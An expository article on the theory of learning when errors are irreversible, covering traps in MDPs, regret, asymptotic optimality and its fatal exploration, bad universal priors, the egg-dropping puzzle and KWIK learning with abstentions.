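# Learning in dangerous environments: how much can be learned when a wrong trial could be fatal

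## What changes when a mistake cannot be undone?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how much experience a program needs before it can predict or act well. Most of its results concern learners that improve by trial and error, and these results assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. The theory of learning in dangerous environments drops that assumption. It deals with learners that do not know at the outset which actions are harmful, when one harmful action may do permanent damage. Researchers have proved limits on what such learners can achieve and have found extra assumptions under which they can do well.

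*Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, describes how rats learn to avoid poisonous food. When a rat finds food with an unfamiliar look or smell, it eats a very small amount first, and it avoids the food afterwards if it becomes ill. The rat can learn from this first taste only because a small amount of the poison doesn't kill it.

### Trials and mentor queries

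A trial is an action that the learner takes in the environment and learns from, such as the rat's nibble, and it can do harm. In a mentor query, the learner asks a mentor, such as a human supervisor or an existing controller, to show what it would do in the current situation. The learner copies the answer, so the query is only as safe as the mentor.

The literature uses the word "query" both for trying an action and for asking a supervisor for help. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention active learners "posing queries or performing experiments". *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) uses the word for trying an action in a given state to see whether it is valid. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses it for requesting a demonstration. A bound of 1,000 queries can therefore mean 1,000 chances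 of injury or 1,000 interruptions of a supervisor.

### How theorists measure learning

Sample complexity is the number of trials, examples or queries a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. In the model Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, the learner must be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ it finds a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. Suppose a drug is harmless up to some unknown dose and harmful above it, and the learner has records of m randomly chosen doses and their outcomes. It adopts the highest dose that did no harm as its limit, so it can err only on doses between that limit and the true one. Its error exceeds ε only if none of the m recorded doses falls in the band just below the true limit that has probability ε. The chance of that is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm), so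 m = ln(1/δ)/ε records are enough. For an error of 1% and a confidence of 95%, that is 300 records, regardless of how many of those doses made somebody ill.

The number of examples a learner needs depends on how rich the class of candidate rules is. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this richness as the size of the largest set of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. For dose limits it is 1, because a single dose can be classified as harmless or harmful depending on the limit, but no limit makes the lower of two doses harmful and the higher one harmless. A class with finite VC dimension is learnable from random examples.

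Learning is harder when an adversary chooses each input after seeing what the learner has done so far. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that such an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) gives the standard recursive form: the dimension is at least d + 1 if some input splits the class of rules into two groups, one for each answer, that both have dimension at least d. With 1,024 candidate dose limits, the adversary can ask about the middle dose and declare the learner's prediction wrong, which leaves 512 candidates. Repeating this leaves only one candidate after ten mistakes. No class of 1,024 rules allows more than ten. *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017) records that the Littlestone dimension lies between the VC dimension and the logarithm of the number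 of rules. On a continuous scale, the adversary can keep halving the range forever. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) uses this argument to show that thresholds on an interval have infinite Littlestone dimension, although their VC dimension is still 1.

Neither dimension accounts for actions that change what happens next. Theorists model such actions with a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action yields a reward and a random next state that depends only on the present state and action. For example, a cleaning robot might work on a landing at the top of some stairs. It earns 0.9 per step for keeping clear of the edge and 1 for sweeping the edge, but each time it sweeps the edge it has a 1% chance of falling. At the foot of the stairs, every action earns 0 and leaves the robot there. A state like this, from which good outcomes are out of reach, is called a trap. An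 MDP in which some states may be unreachable from others is called a multichain MDP.

The horizon T is the number of steps over which the learner's performance counts, and regret is the gap between what a reference policy would have earned over that time and what the learner earned. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) With sₜ and aₜ for the learner's states and actions, and s′ₜ and a′ₜ for those of the reference policy on its own separate run from the same starting state:

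Regret(T) = E[Σ r(s′ₜ, a′ₜ)] − E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

If the reference policy avoids the edge for 1,000 steps, it earns 900. A robot that sweeps the edge and falls on the tenth step earns 10, so its regret on that run is 890.

### Where standard guarantees rely on recovery

Many guarantees in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act from rewards, rely on resets to avoid permanent losses. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) describes the episodic setting, in which the state returns to a starting distribution after every H steps, whatever the learner has done. H, the length of one episode, is often called the horizon. A robot that falls down the stairs in this setting loses at most the rest of the episode, because the reset returns it to a starting position. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) treats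 the reset as an intervention beyond the system's own capability. It proposes to evaluate learners by their regret and also by the number of resets they use, which the episodic setting does not count against them.

Where there are no resets, theorists usually require that the states be connected in one of several ways, which Osband and Van Roy list. In an ergodic MDP, every policy eventually leads from any state to any other. In a communicating MDP, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. A weakly communicating MDP may also contain states that the learner eventually leaves for good under every policy. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) uses "ergodic" for what Osband and Van Roy call "communicating". Cohen and colleagues point out that such an MDP poses no real danger, because the learner can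 recover from every mistake.

How long recovery takes matters, as well as whether it is possible. The diameter of an MDP is the expected number of steps that the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the square root of S·A·d·T, for S states, A actions, diameter d and T steps. If a passer-by returns the fallen robot after 10,000 steps on average instead of 100, this lower bound becomes ten times as large. If nobody ever returns it, the diameter is infinite, and a guarantee that depends on the diameter no longer limits regret.

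Scoring a learner only on the situations it has brought about is a less conspicuous way to assume recovery. Strehl, Li and Littman (2012), in *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees*, use a measure due to Sham Kakade that counts the steps at which the learner's policy falls more than ε short of the best policy *from its current state*. All policies are equally worthless at the foot of the stairs, so the robot that fell on the tenth step makes at most ten errors by this measure, and a robot that falls on the first step makes at most one. Asymptotic optimality also judges the learner from where it stands, requiring that its expected future reward approach the best available from there. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent in a trap is therefore acting optimally. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) considers a loss averaged over the states that the algorithm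 visits, and presents it as a way to soften the effect of early irreversible mistakes, but it softens only their effect on the score and does not help the robot recover.

A reasonable defence of this way of scoring is that it separates the quality of a learner's decisions from the luck of its position, and Strehl and colleagues believe that it captures the essence of measuring learning. For a spam filter the distinction hardly matters, because a misfiled message does not normally determine which messages arrive next. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the standard model of online learning, where the learner must perform while it learns, also uses the best policy on the same sequence of inputs as its comparison. Once actions have lasting effects, however, the score omits the main harm that a bad action does, whereas the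 regret defined above includes it by using separate runs for the learner and the reference.

### Sublinear and subconstant regret

Online learning usually aims for sublinear regret, which means that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average regret per step goes to zero. A learner that makes 1,000 errors in a million steps has an error rate of 0.1%. That rate is excellent for sorting email, but useless if the first error is fatal and little better if only some errors are fatal. If each of the 1,000 errors independently has a 1% chance of being fatal, the learner survives all of them with probability 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000.

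A catastrophe is an error that no later behaviour can repair, so it calls for a stricter goal. That goal is subconstant regret, which means that total regret goes to zero as T grows. In the table, the number of errors grows as √T, while the expected number of catastrophes shrinks as 1/√T.

| Horizon T | Total errors, growing as √T | Errors per step | Expected catastrophes, shrinking as 1/√T |
|---|---|---|---|
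| 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |

Plaut and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that the total harm falls as the horizon grows, because the designer sets the learner's caution with the horizon in mind. The total cannot fall within a single run. A learner built to run for 100 steps might accept a risk of one in a thousand at each step. One built for a million steps would have to hold the risk to one in a billion from the first step to obtain the figures in the last column.

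Regret, even when subconstant, measures a learner's performance relative to a reference. If the reference is a mentor who causes a catastrophe in one run out of fifty, a learner that matches the mentor perfectly will cause catastrophes at the same rate.

### Four kinds of danger

Results are hard to compare without knowing the consequences of an error in each model. In the mildest case, each error causes a bounded loss and the losses add up, so sublinear regret is a sensible goal.

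Other models allow a limited amount of damage. A clinical trial, for instance, may have to stop after five serious reactions, so the learner has to find out what it can before then. The usual formal version is a constrained MDP, in which the learner must earn reward while keeping a separate measure of damage under a limit. The limit often applies to expected damage, so a rare run can do a great deal of damage if the other runs do little enough to keep the average under the limit.

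An error may also end only the current episode. Reboul and colleagues study MDPs in which an invalid action sends the learner to a "cemetery" state, where it earns nothing until the next episode begins. Each attempted action, valid or not, reveals the exact value of a linear score whose sign determines validity. A fatal attempt in an untested direction therefore reveals one more unknown, and a sensible learner never repeats an action that it could have known to be invalid. With episodes of 100 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and 20 independent unknowns, their optimistic algorithm dies at most 20 times before it knows all it needs to, and it loses at most 2,000 units of reward, however many episodes follow. On the worst instance, every algorithm loses at least 475 units once there are 19 or more episodes. Reboul and colleagues remark that a cemetery state makes an episodic setting necessary.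 Without another episode, the learner could learn nothing after its first death.

Cohen and colleagues suggest two formal definitions of a fatal error. Either all future rewards are 0, or future observations and rewards no longer depend on what the agent does. The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues uses probabilities instead. Each step has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and the product of these chances over all T steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. If that chance is 99.9% at each step, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps is about 37%.

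A car crash that would only end an episode in a simulator may be fatal on the road. Plaut and colleagues argue against doing all the learning in a simulator, because sufficiently general agents will meet situations in the world that their training did not contain, and machine learning models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. This argument is weaker for a machine with a narrow task in a closed building, where a designer may be able to simulate most of what can happen.

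### Three assumptions that make learning possible

A learner that faces an irreversible choice between two unknown actions can only guess if it has no other information, so some assumption is unavoidable. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions in the literature into three groups: all errors are recoverable, the learner has prior knowledge, or it has outside help.

The resets, connected MDPs and forgiving scores described above are all forms of the recoverability assumption. This assumption is the most common and has the largest body of results. Whether it holds depends on the environment, and the learner cannot always check it without risking a mistake that cannot be undone.

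Prior knowledge can be a known safety constraint, which lets the learner tell beforehand which actions cause catastrophe, or a safe seed, which is a set of actions, states or policies known to be safe before learning starts. Rats seem to have prior knowledge too. In experiments that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David recount, they learned to avoid food followed by nausea but not food followed by an electric shock, as if they had a built-in expectation about what food can do. In practice, theorists combine assumptions. For example, the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues points to two algorithms for constrained MDPs that satisfy initially unknown safety constraints. Both require a strictly safe policy at the start, periodic resets and the ability to observe the safety costs.

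Outside help usually comes from a mentor who has already done the dangerous part of the learning, so the learner doesn't have to. The learner must still recognise when to ask for help.

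## Why can no learner be safe in every environment?

### The Heaven or Hell problem

A short calculation about an example that Plaut and colleagues call the Heaven or Hell problem shows why an extra assumption is needed. A learner starts with two untried actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, the other leads to a state that gives 0 forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* traces a version of the example to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter.

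Suppose the learner picks the left-hand action with probability p. This probability is the same whichever action is the good one, because the learner has not observed anything yet. Over T steps the best policy earns T. If the left-hand action leads to Heaven, the learner earns pT on average, so its regret is (1 − p)T. If that action leads to Hell, its regret is pT. The two regrets add up to T, so for every algorithm at least one of them is T/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin gives T/2 in both cases, while a learner that does not randomise has regret T in one of them. With ten untried actions, only one of which leads to Heaven, regret averages 0.9T over the ten possible positions of the good action.

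*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) counts a class of problems as learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret on it. A class that contains both versions of the Heaven or Hell problem fails this test. Leike and colleagues prove sublinear regret for a very broad class of environments, but only by assuming that the learner can recover from its mistakes, an assumption they describe as unavoidable.

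### When the learner can decline the gamble

Real learners often have a familiar action to fall back on. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of s per step, with s between 0 and 1, and one untried action leads irreversibly to a reward of either 1 or 0 per step. The learner tries that action on the first step with probability r and otherwise stays with the safe option permanently. If the untried action leads to 0, the best policy gets s per step and the learner gets (1 − r)s on average, so it falls short by rs. If the action leads to 1, the best policy gets 1 per step and the learner falls short by (1 − r)(1 − s) on average.

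Raising r increases the loss in the bad world and reduces it in the good one. The larger of the two losses is therefore smallest when they are equal, at r = 1 − s, where the learner loses s(1 − s) per step in either world. If the safe option pays 0.9, the learner should gamble one time in ten, and it loses 0.09 per step. This loss is greatest when s is one half, at 0.25 per step, a quarter of the maximum reward.

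More time does not help, because the safe option gives the same reward in both worlds, so taking it teaches the learner nothing about the untried action. Postponing the trial only changes u, the expected share of the T steps from the trial onward. The learner's losses per step are then us and (1 − u)(1 − s), the same formulas with u in place of r. When s is one half, the unavoidable loss is 250 over 1,000 steps and 250,000 over a million. If the trial were reversible, the learner could try the action once, return to the safe option if it got no reward, and lose at most half a unit in total.

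Doing nothing is sometimes the safe option. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a policy that works well in familiar situations. The reward for committing is at most 1, but the loss can be any size, and the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations. The paper compares two worlds in which the learner faces T rounds, all in situations at distance T from the familiar one. Committing always gives a reward of 1 in the good world and 1 − LT in the bad one. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, a single commitment loses 999 in the bad world, and abstaining in every round forgoes 1,000 in the good one. The learner cannot tell the worlds apart until it commits, so its regret, averaged over the two, is at least 499.5. This model contains no traps, but a single loss about as large as everything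 the learner could hope to earn has the same effect.

### Asymptotic optimality

Since low regret is out of reach, a theorist might settle for a learner that eventually behaves well, even if it lost a lot earlier. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) define two versions of this goal in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Both use the value of a policy, which is its expected discounted future reward from the present position, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best available value goes to zero in every environment of a given class. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

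Under both versions, an agent is judged only from its current situation, so the Heaven or Hell problem does not rule out asymptotic optimality. The goal is demanding because Lattimore and Hutter require success in every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate, including those whose rules change after a billion steps.

They prove that no policy without randomness can be strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, for any computable way of discounting. In one environment, "up" gives a reward of one half and "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each one lowers its value. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for ever. The agent never makes that run, so it receives the same rewards in both environments. In the second, its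 value is never more than one half, although a value of at least three quarters is available.

This argument doesn't apply to an agent that explores at random times, because nobody can build an environment around a schedule that isn't set in advance. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed such an agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Its probability of exploring rises with how much it expects to learn, and it is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided it looks only a bounded distance ahead.

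### Why exploring everything is fatal

A year later, the same researchers proved that any agent with this guarantee comes to harm in a dangerous environment. The cleaning robot on its landing illustrates the reasoning. It earns 1 instead of 0.9 when it sweeps the edge, but has a 1% chance of falling. If the robot values the future enough, its best policy is to avoid the edge.

Suppose that an asymptotically optimal robot sweeps the edge 99 times and then never sweeps it again. Another environment could match the real one except that the hundredth sweep brings the maximum reward for ever. A program could simulate this environment, so it belongs to the class. The robot never makes the hundredth sweep, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the imagined one, it is always one sweep away from a value of 1, but its own value stays at 0.9 or less. It is therefore not asymptotically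 optimal there. The same argument applies if the robot stops after any other number of sweeps. To remain asymptotically optimal across the class, it has to go on sweeping the edge without limit for as long as it stays on the landing. After 500 sweeps, its chance of still being there is 0.7%.

Cohen and colleagues generalise this to any event. They call an event accessible infinitely often if there is a recognisable situation that keeps recurring and a computable plan that, started from there, would bring the event about within a fixed number of steps with at least some fixed probability ε above zero. They also assume that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action has a value approaching 1. Under these conditions, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out every computable plan, for any number of steps, from every recurring situation infinitely often.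 The probability that the event has still not happened after N attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. Even if ε is one in a million, the probability that it has not happened after ten million attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000. So with probability 1, either the event happens or it stops being accessible infinitely often.

When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the agent "destroyed" if the event happens and "incapacitated" if it becomes inaccessible. They defend the second word by arguing that a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself, so an agent that lacks those means has lost much of its capacity. They compare it to a psychiatric patient whom the hospital does not trust with a pen. The word fits less well if the event is narrow. A railing around the landing would make a fall inaccessible, and the robot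 would clean as well as before. The theorem applies to any choice of event, including the agent burning down the building or injuring a passer-by.

The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Either they are destroyed or destruction stops being regularly accessible, meaning that no situation with a fixed chance of destruction keeps taking up a positive fraction of their time. The no-heaven assumption is mild, and Cohen and colleagues note that the same result holds without it for every asymptotically optimal agent designed so far. Earlier work had shown that agents with sublinear regret in connected MDPs fall into traps when traps exist. These results show a similar danger for asymptotic optimality, which is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret.

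The theorem concerns agents that have to succeed in every computable environment, including one in which eternal bliss follows the hundredth sweep. A designer who could rule out that environment would remove the robot's reason to make the hundredth sweep, but would be supplying prior knowledge. As a child, one of the researchers who proved the theorem wondered whether he could fly by jumping from a sufficient height. He never tried, as an asymptotically optimal agent would have to, so he could not be certain that he wasn't missing something wonderful.

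The theorem also sets no time by which the agent will be destroyed. An agent could explore so rarely that it survives far longer than anyone needs it, but the guarantee that it will eventually perform well has no deadline either. Michael Cohen concluded in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, that exploration isn't safe, so an agent should leave it to a person or some other trusted entity. The 2020 paper includes an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, although Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 that an agent that asks its mentor too rarely may still cause a catastrophe.

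### Can a prior settle the question?

A Bayesian would reject the demand for success in every environment. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in, and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under those probabilities. In the example with a safe option, an agent that gives the good world probability g expects a reward of g per step from the gamble and s from the safe option, so it gambles if g is greater than s, without needing to balance its losses across the two worlds.

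The choice then depends on the prior. When the safe option gives a reward of one half, an agent with g = 0.51 gambles at once, while an agent with g = 0.49 never does. Both act optimally given their own probabilities, but in the good world the cautious agent keeps getting half the reward it could and never sees evidence of its error. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, remark that a Bayesian agent can fail to reach optimal behaviour even when it considers only finitely many deterministic environments and gives each a positive probability.

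Theorists have studied this problem mainly through AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI has a universal prior, which gives every computable environment a positive probability, but it is not asymptotically optimal because it can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent's prior probability that it never gives a reward is one half. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even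 if the action starts giving rewards at step 150.

Cohen and colleagues think their theorem makes it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring. The agent can then avoid being destroyed, though it runs a small risk of missing something better. Whether that risk is really small depends on how well the agent's prior fits the world.

### How bad a prior can be

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examine how far a universal prior can mislead an agent. For any computable policy, however poor, and any universal prior, they construct an environment that behaves exactly as the prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. They then mix this environment into the original prior with a large weight to produce a new universal prior, which they call dogmatic.

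An agent with the dogmatic prior cannot learn that the threat is empty. As long as it follows the policy, the threatening environment and the original prior predict the same observations, so no observation changes their relative weights. With the construction's parameter ε at 0.01, the agent assigns about 99% probability to permanent punishment for any deviation, so deviating has an expected value below 0.01 even if it would otherwise earn the maximum reward. The agent therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01, even though no punishment exists and a reward of 1 may be available. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly, so AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing.

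They also reverse the construction by taking the first action that a given version of AIXI would choose and building an environment where that action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. This can be done for any version of AIXI. Under a second universal prior that puts nearly all its weight on this environment, AIXI scores close to 0 and any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. The Heaven or Hell problem is then a disagreement between two priors, both of which give every computable environment a nonzero probability.

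Leike and Hutter concede that such priors are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A universal prior usually comes from a programming language and gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. One could require that short programs translate between the chosen language and some reference language, which would limit the bias but leave the choice of reference open. The requirement is also weaker than it looks, because with ε at 0.01, translating from the reference language into the language behind the dogmatic prior takes only seven extra bits. Translating the other way can take many more.

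The choice of language matters much less in pure prediction. A predictor with a universal prior sees the right answer after every guess, so changing the language alters its total number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so its prior can stay wrong about all other actions indefinitely, even when its predictions about its own behaviour become accurate. Leike and Hutter mention an exception for ergodic MDPs, where an agent that looks further and further ahead can explore without losing too much, and the Bayesian policy becomes strongly asymptotically optimal.

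The usual remedy for a bad prior is to make the agent explore more than the prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that this agent's expected shortfall from the best available value goes to zero over time in every environment of the class it considers.

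In a dangerous environment, Thompson sampling brings back the problem it was meant to remedy. Suppose again that the safe option gives a reward of one half, and that the agent gives the good world a probability of only 1%. A Bayesian agent never takes the gamble. A Thompson sampler has a 1% chance of drawing the good world, and so taking the gamble, on each draw, and the safe option provides no evidence that would change this probability. After 500 draws, the chance that it has taken the gamble is above 99%. This corrects an overly pessimistic prior if the world is good, but if the world is bad, the agent has given up a steady reward for nothing, despite having considered the bad world 99% likely.

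## How many queries does learning take if few or no errors are allowed?

### Searching for a breaking point

A component survives every stress level up to an unknown threshold and breaks at every level above it. An engineer wants to find that threshold among n levels, testing one level per trial, and may break at most k components. This is the egg-dropping puzzle, with floors as the stress levels and eggs as the components. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, state that with two eggs and n floors, the puzzle takes √(2n) drops, up to an additive constant.

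The exact answer follows from looking at the first trial. Let N(q, k) be the largest number of levels that q trials can settle with at most k breakages. If the first component breaks, the answer lies below the tested level, and the engineer has q − 1 trials and k − 1 breakages left, enough for N(q − 1, k − 1) levels. If it survives, the engineer still has k breakages and can deal with N(q − 1, k) levels above. Adding the tested level gives

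N(q, k) = 1 + N(q − 1, k − 1) + N(q − 1, k),

where N is 0 if there are no trials or no breakages left. The solution is

N(q, k) = C(q, 1) + C(q, 2) + … + C(q, k),

where C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of q. To check it, replace each C(q, i) with C(q − 1, i − 1) + C(q − 1, i). The first parts add up to 1 + N(q − 1, k − 1) and the second parts to N(q − 1, k). So q trials are enough for n levels whenever n is at most N(q, k).

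No plan can do better. There are n + 1 possible answers, because the component may fail even at the lowest level, and each answer must produce a different sequence of breakages and survivals. Only 1 + N(q, k) sequences of q trials contain at most k breakages, so n cannot exceed N(q, k).

With two breakages allowed, 13 trials can cover only 13 + 78 = 91 levels, but 14 can cover 14 + 91 = 105, which is enough for 100 levels. The engineer starts at level 14. If the component breaks there, the engineer tests the second one at levels 1 to 13 in order. If it survives, the engineer moves up 13 levels to 27, then 12 levels to 39, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 14 trials.

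| Breakages allowed | Trials for 100 levels | Trials for 10,000 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | impossible |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 14 | 141 |
| 3 | 9 | 40 |
| No limit | 7 | 14 |

If only one breakage is allowed, the engineer has to climb one level at a time. Skipping a level is risky because a breakage would then leave two candidates for the breaking point and nothing to test them with.

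With no breakages allowed, the sum has no terms, so N is 0 for any number of trials. Testing any level that the engineer doesn't already know to be safe might break the component, and repeating a known safe level teaches the engineer nothing new. Accepting a small risk doesn't help much. If all 101 answers are equally likely, testing level 5 breaks the component with probability 5/101, or about 5%, and a success adds only five levels to the safe range. Climbing to level 5 one step at a time carries the same total risk.

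The puzzle assumes that a breakage destroys one component without damaging the test rig or the other components, and that a component that survives a trial isn't weakened by it.

### Halving and admissions of ignorance

The engineer chooses which level to test, but many learners can't choose their inputs. Suppose lorries weighing 1 to 7 tonnes arrive at a bridge in any order, and a learner must predict whether the bridge will hold each one. The weight limit is a whole number of tonnes from 0 to 7. Someone with the original drawings can work out the correct answer without sending the lorry across. Each possible limit is a rule, and the eight rules form a class H that contains the correct one.

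If the learner is told the correct answer after every prediction, it can use the halving algorithm, which keeps all the rules that fit the answers so far and predicts what most of them imply. When a prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong too and are discarded. If there are eight rules at first, one error leaves at most four, two leave at most two, and three leave only the correct one. In general, if there are |H| rules at first, M errors leave at most |H|/2^M. The correct rule always survives, so M is at most log₂|H|.

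Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study a stricter model, called KWIK after the title's initials. The learner must not make errors, but it may say "I don't know", and it is told the correct answer only when it does. An adversary chooses the inputs. Any other answer must be within ε of the truth. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must stay below a bound that does not depend on the number of inputs.

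The enumeration algorithm answers only when all the remaining rules give the same answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know" and receives the correct answer, which eliminates at least one rule because the rules disagreed. The correct rule always remains, so the algorithm outputs "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times, which is seven times for the bridge.

A learner that must never err cannot do better on the bridge. Suppose the limit is 7 tonnes and the lorries arrive from lightest to heaviest. When a lorry of w tonnes arrives, the replies so far are consistent with every limit from w − 1 to 7. The answer "safe" would be wrong if the limit were w − 1, and "unsafe" would be wrong if it were 7. So the learner has to say that it doesn't know, and the reply eliminates only the limit w − 1. This happens with all seven lorries.

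Learning the same class can therefore take three errors or seven admissions, and the gap widens quickly with size. For a million possible limits, the figures are 19 errors and 999,999 admissions. Sayedi and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which each rule singles out one item. If exactly one of 2^20 varieties of mushroom is poisonous, a learner that calls every variety harmless until proved wrong makes one error, but a KWIK learner may need 1,048,575 admissions. That one error is calling the poisonous variety harmless, so a learner that acts on its answers would be poisoned.

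Structure in the problem can limit how often a learner must say "I don't know". Li and colleagues describe a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one particular patron is present and another, the peacemaker, is absent. With 20 patrons there are over a million possible groups but only 380 candidate pairs, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 379 times to predict every fight. Numerical answers help even more. Learning a linear function of d variables takes only d such admissions, although there are infinitely many such functions, because each exact answer fixes one more unknown. The same fact limits the number of deaths in Reboul and colleagues' model.

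A learner must admit ignorance more often when its observations are noisy. To estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, the algorithm in *Knows What It Knows* has to admit ignorance 738 times. For linear functions observed with noise, the bound on the number of admissions rises from d to roughly d³/ε⁴.

### What one permitted error buys

Sayedi and colleagues relax KWIK by letting the learner make up to k errors, and they assume that it receives the correct answer after every round. With one error allowed, the learner counts how many of the remaining rules give each answer for the current input. If fewer than √|H| rules are in the minority, it predicts the majority answer. Otherwise it answers "I don't know". Each "I don't know" before the first error eliminates at least √|H| rules, so there can be at most √|H| of these answers. An error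 leaves fewer than √|H| rules, and enumeration then needs fewer than √|H| further "I don't know" answers. The total is at most 2√|H|, and choosing the threshold more carefully reduces it to about √(2|H|). With k errors allowed, the same method needs at most (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)) "I don't know" answers.

This is the egg puzzle with k + 1 eggs. A learner that has used up its errors must go through the remaining rules one admission at a time, just as a tester with one egg must go up floor by floor. The tester's last breakage corresponds to an admission about an input that turns out to be harmful, but in KWIK the learner has only asked about that input, so no harm is done.

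Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, find the exact trade-off for any individual class. Their measure, E(H, k), is the largest number of rounds ending in an error or an admission that an adversary can force on a deterministic learner that never makes more than k errors. Write H(x, y) for the rules in H that give answer y on input x. For a finite class and k of at least 1,

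E(H, k) = 1 + max min{ E(H(x, y), k − 1), E(H(x, not y), k) },

where the maximum is over all answers y and all inputs x on which the rules disagree. The adversary picks x and y. If the learner predicts "not y", the adversary makes y the correct answer, and the learner goes on with one permitted error fewer. If the learner admits ignorance, the adversary makes "not y" the correct answer. The learner picks whichever response leaves it better off. When k is 0 it can only admit ignorance, so E(H, 0) is 1 plus the largest value of E(H(x, y), 0). A single rule has E = 0.

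For n possible limits, like those of the bridge, Zhang and Chaudhuri show that E(H, k) is the largest t for which 1 + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) is at most n. They also prove that no other class of n rules has a larger E(H, k). For the bridge, allowing one error reduces the total from seven rounds to three. The table gives the figures for 10,000 rules.

| Errors allowed | General bound, (k + 1)·\|H\|^(1/(k+1)) | Exact worst case, errors plus admissions |
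|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| 1 | 200 | 140 |
| 2 | 64 | 39 |
| 3 | 40 | 22 |

The formula is nearly the same as the one for the egg-dropping problem, but it rounds down instead of up. With 101 possible limits and one permitted error, it gives 13, while a tester with two eggs and 100 floors needs 14 drops. The rounding differs because the tester chooses the floors and must distinguish all 101 possible answers. Here the adversary chooses the inputs and can prolong the game only while enough rules remain.

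Most of the saving comes from the first permitted error, so whether to permit it depends on how harmful an error is compared with an abstention. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the extreme case in which an error carries an infinite loss and an abstention a finite one. With 10,000 rules, permitting one error lowers the worst-case loss if an error is less harmful than about 9,860 abstentions. This could be worthwhile if the error is a wrongly blocked card payment, but never if it would destroy the learner.

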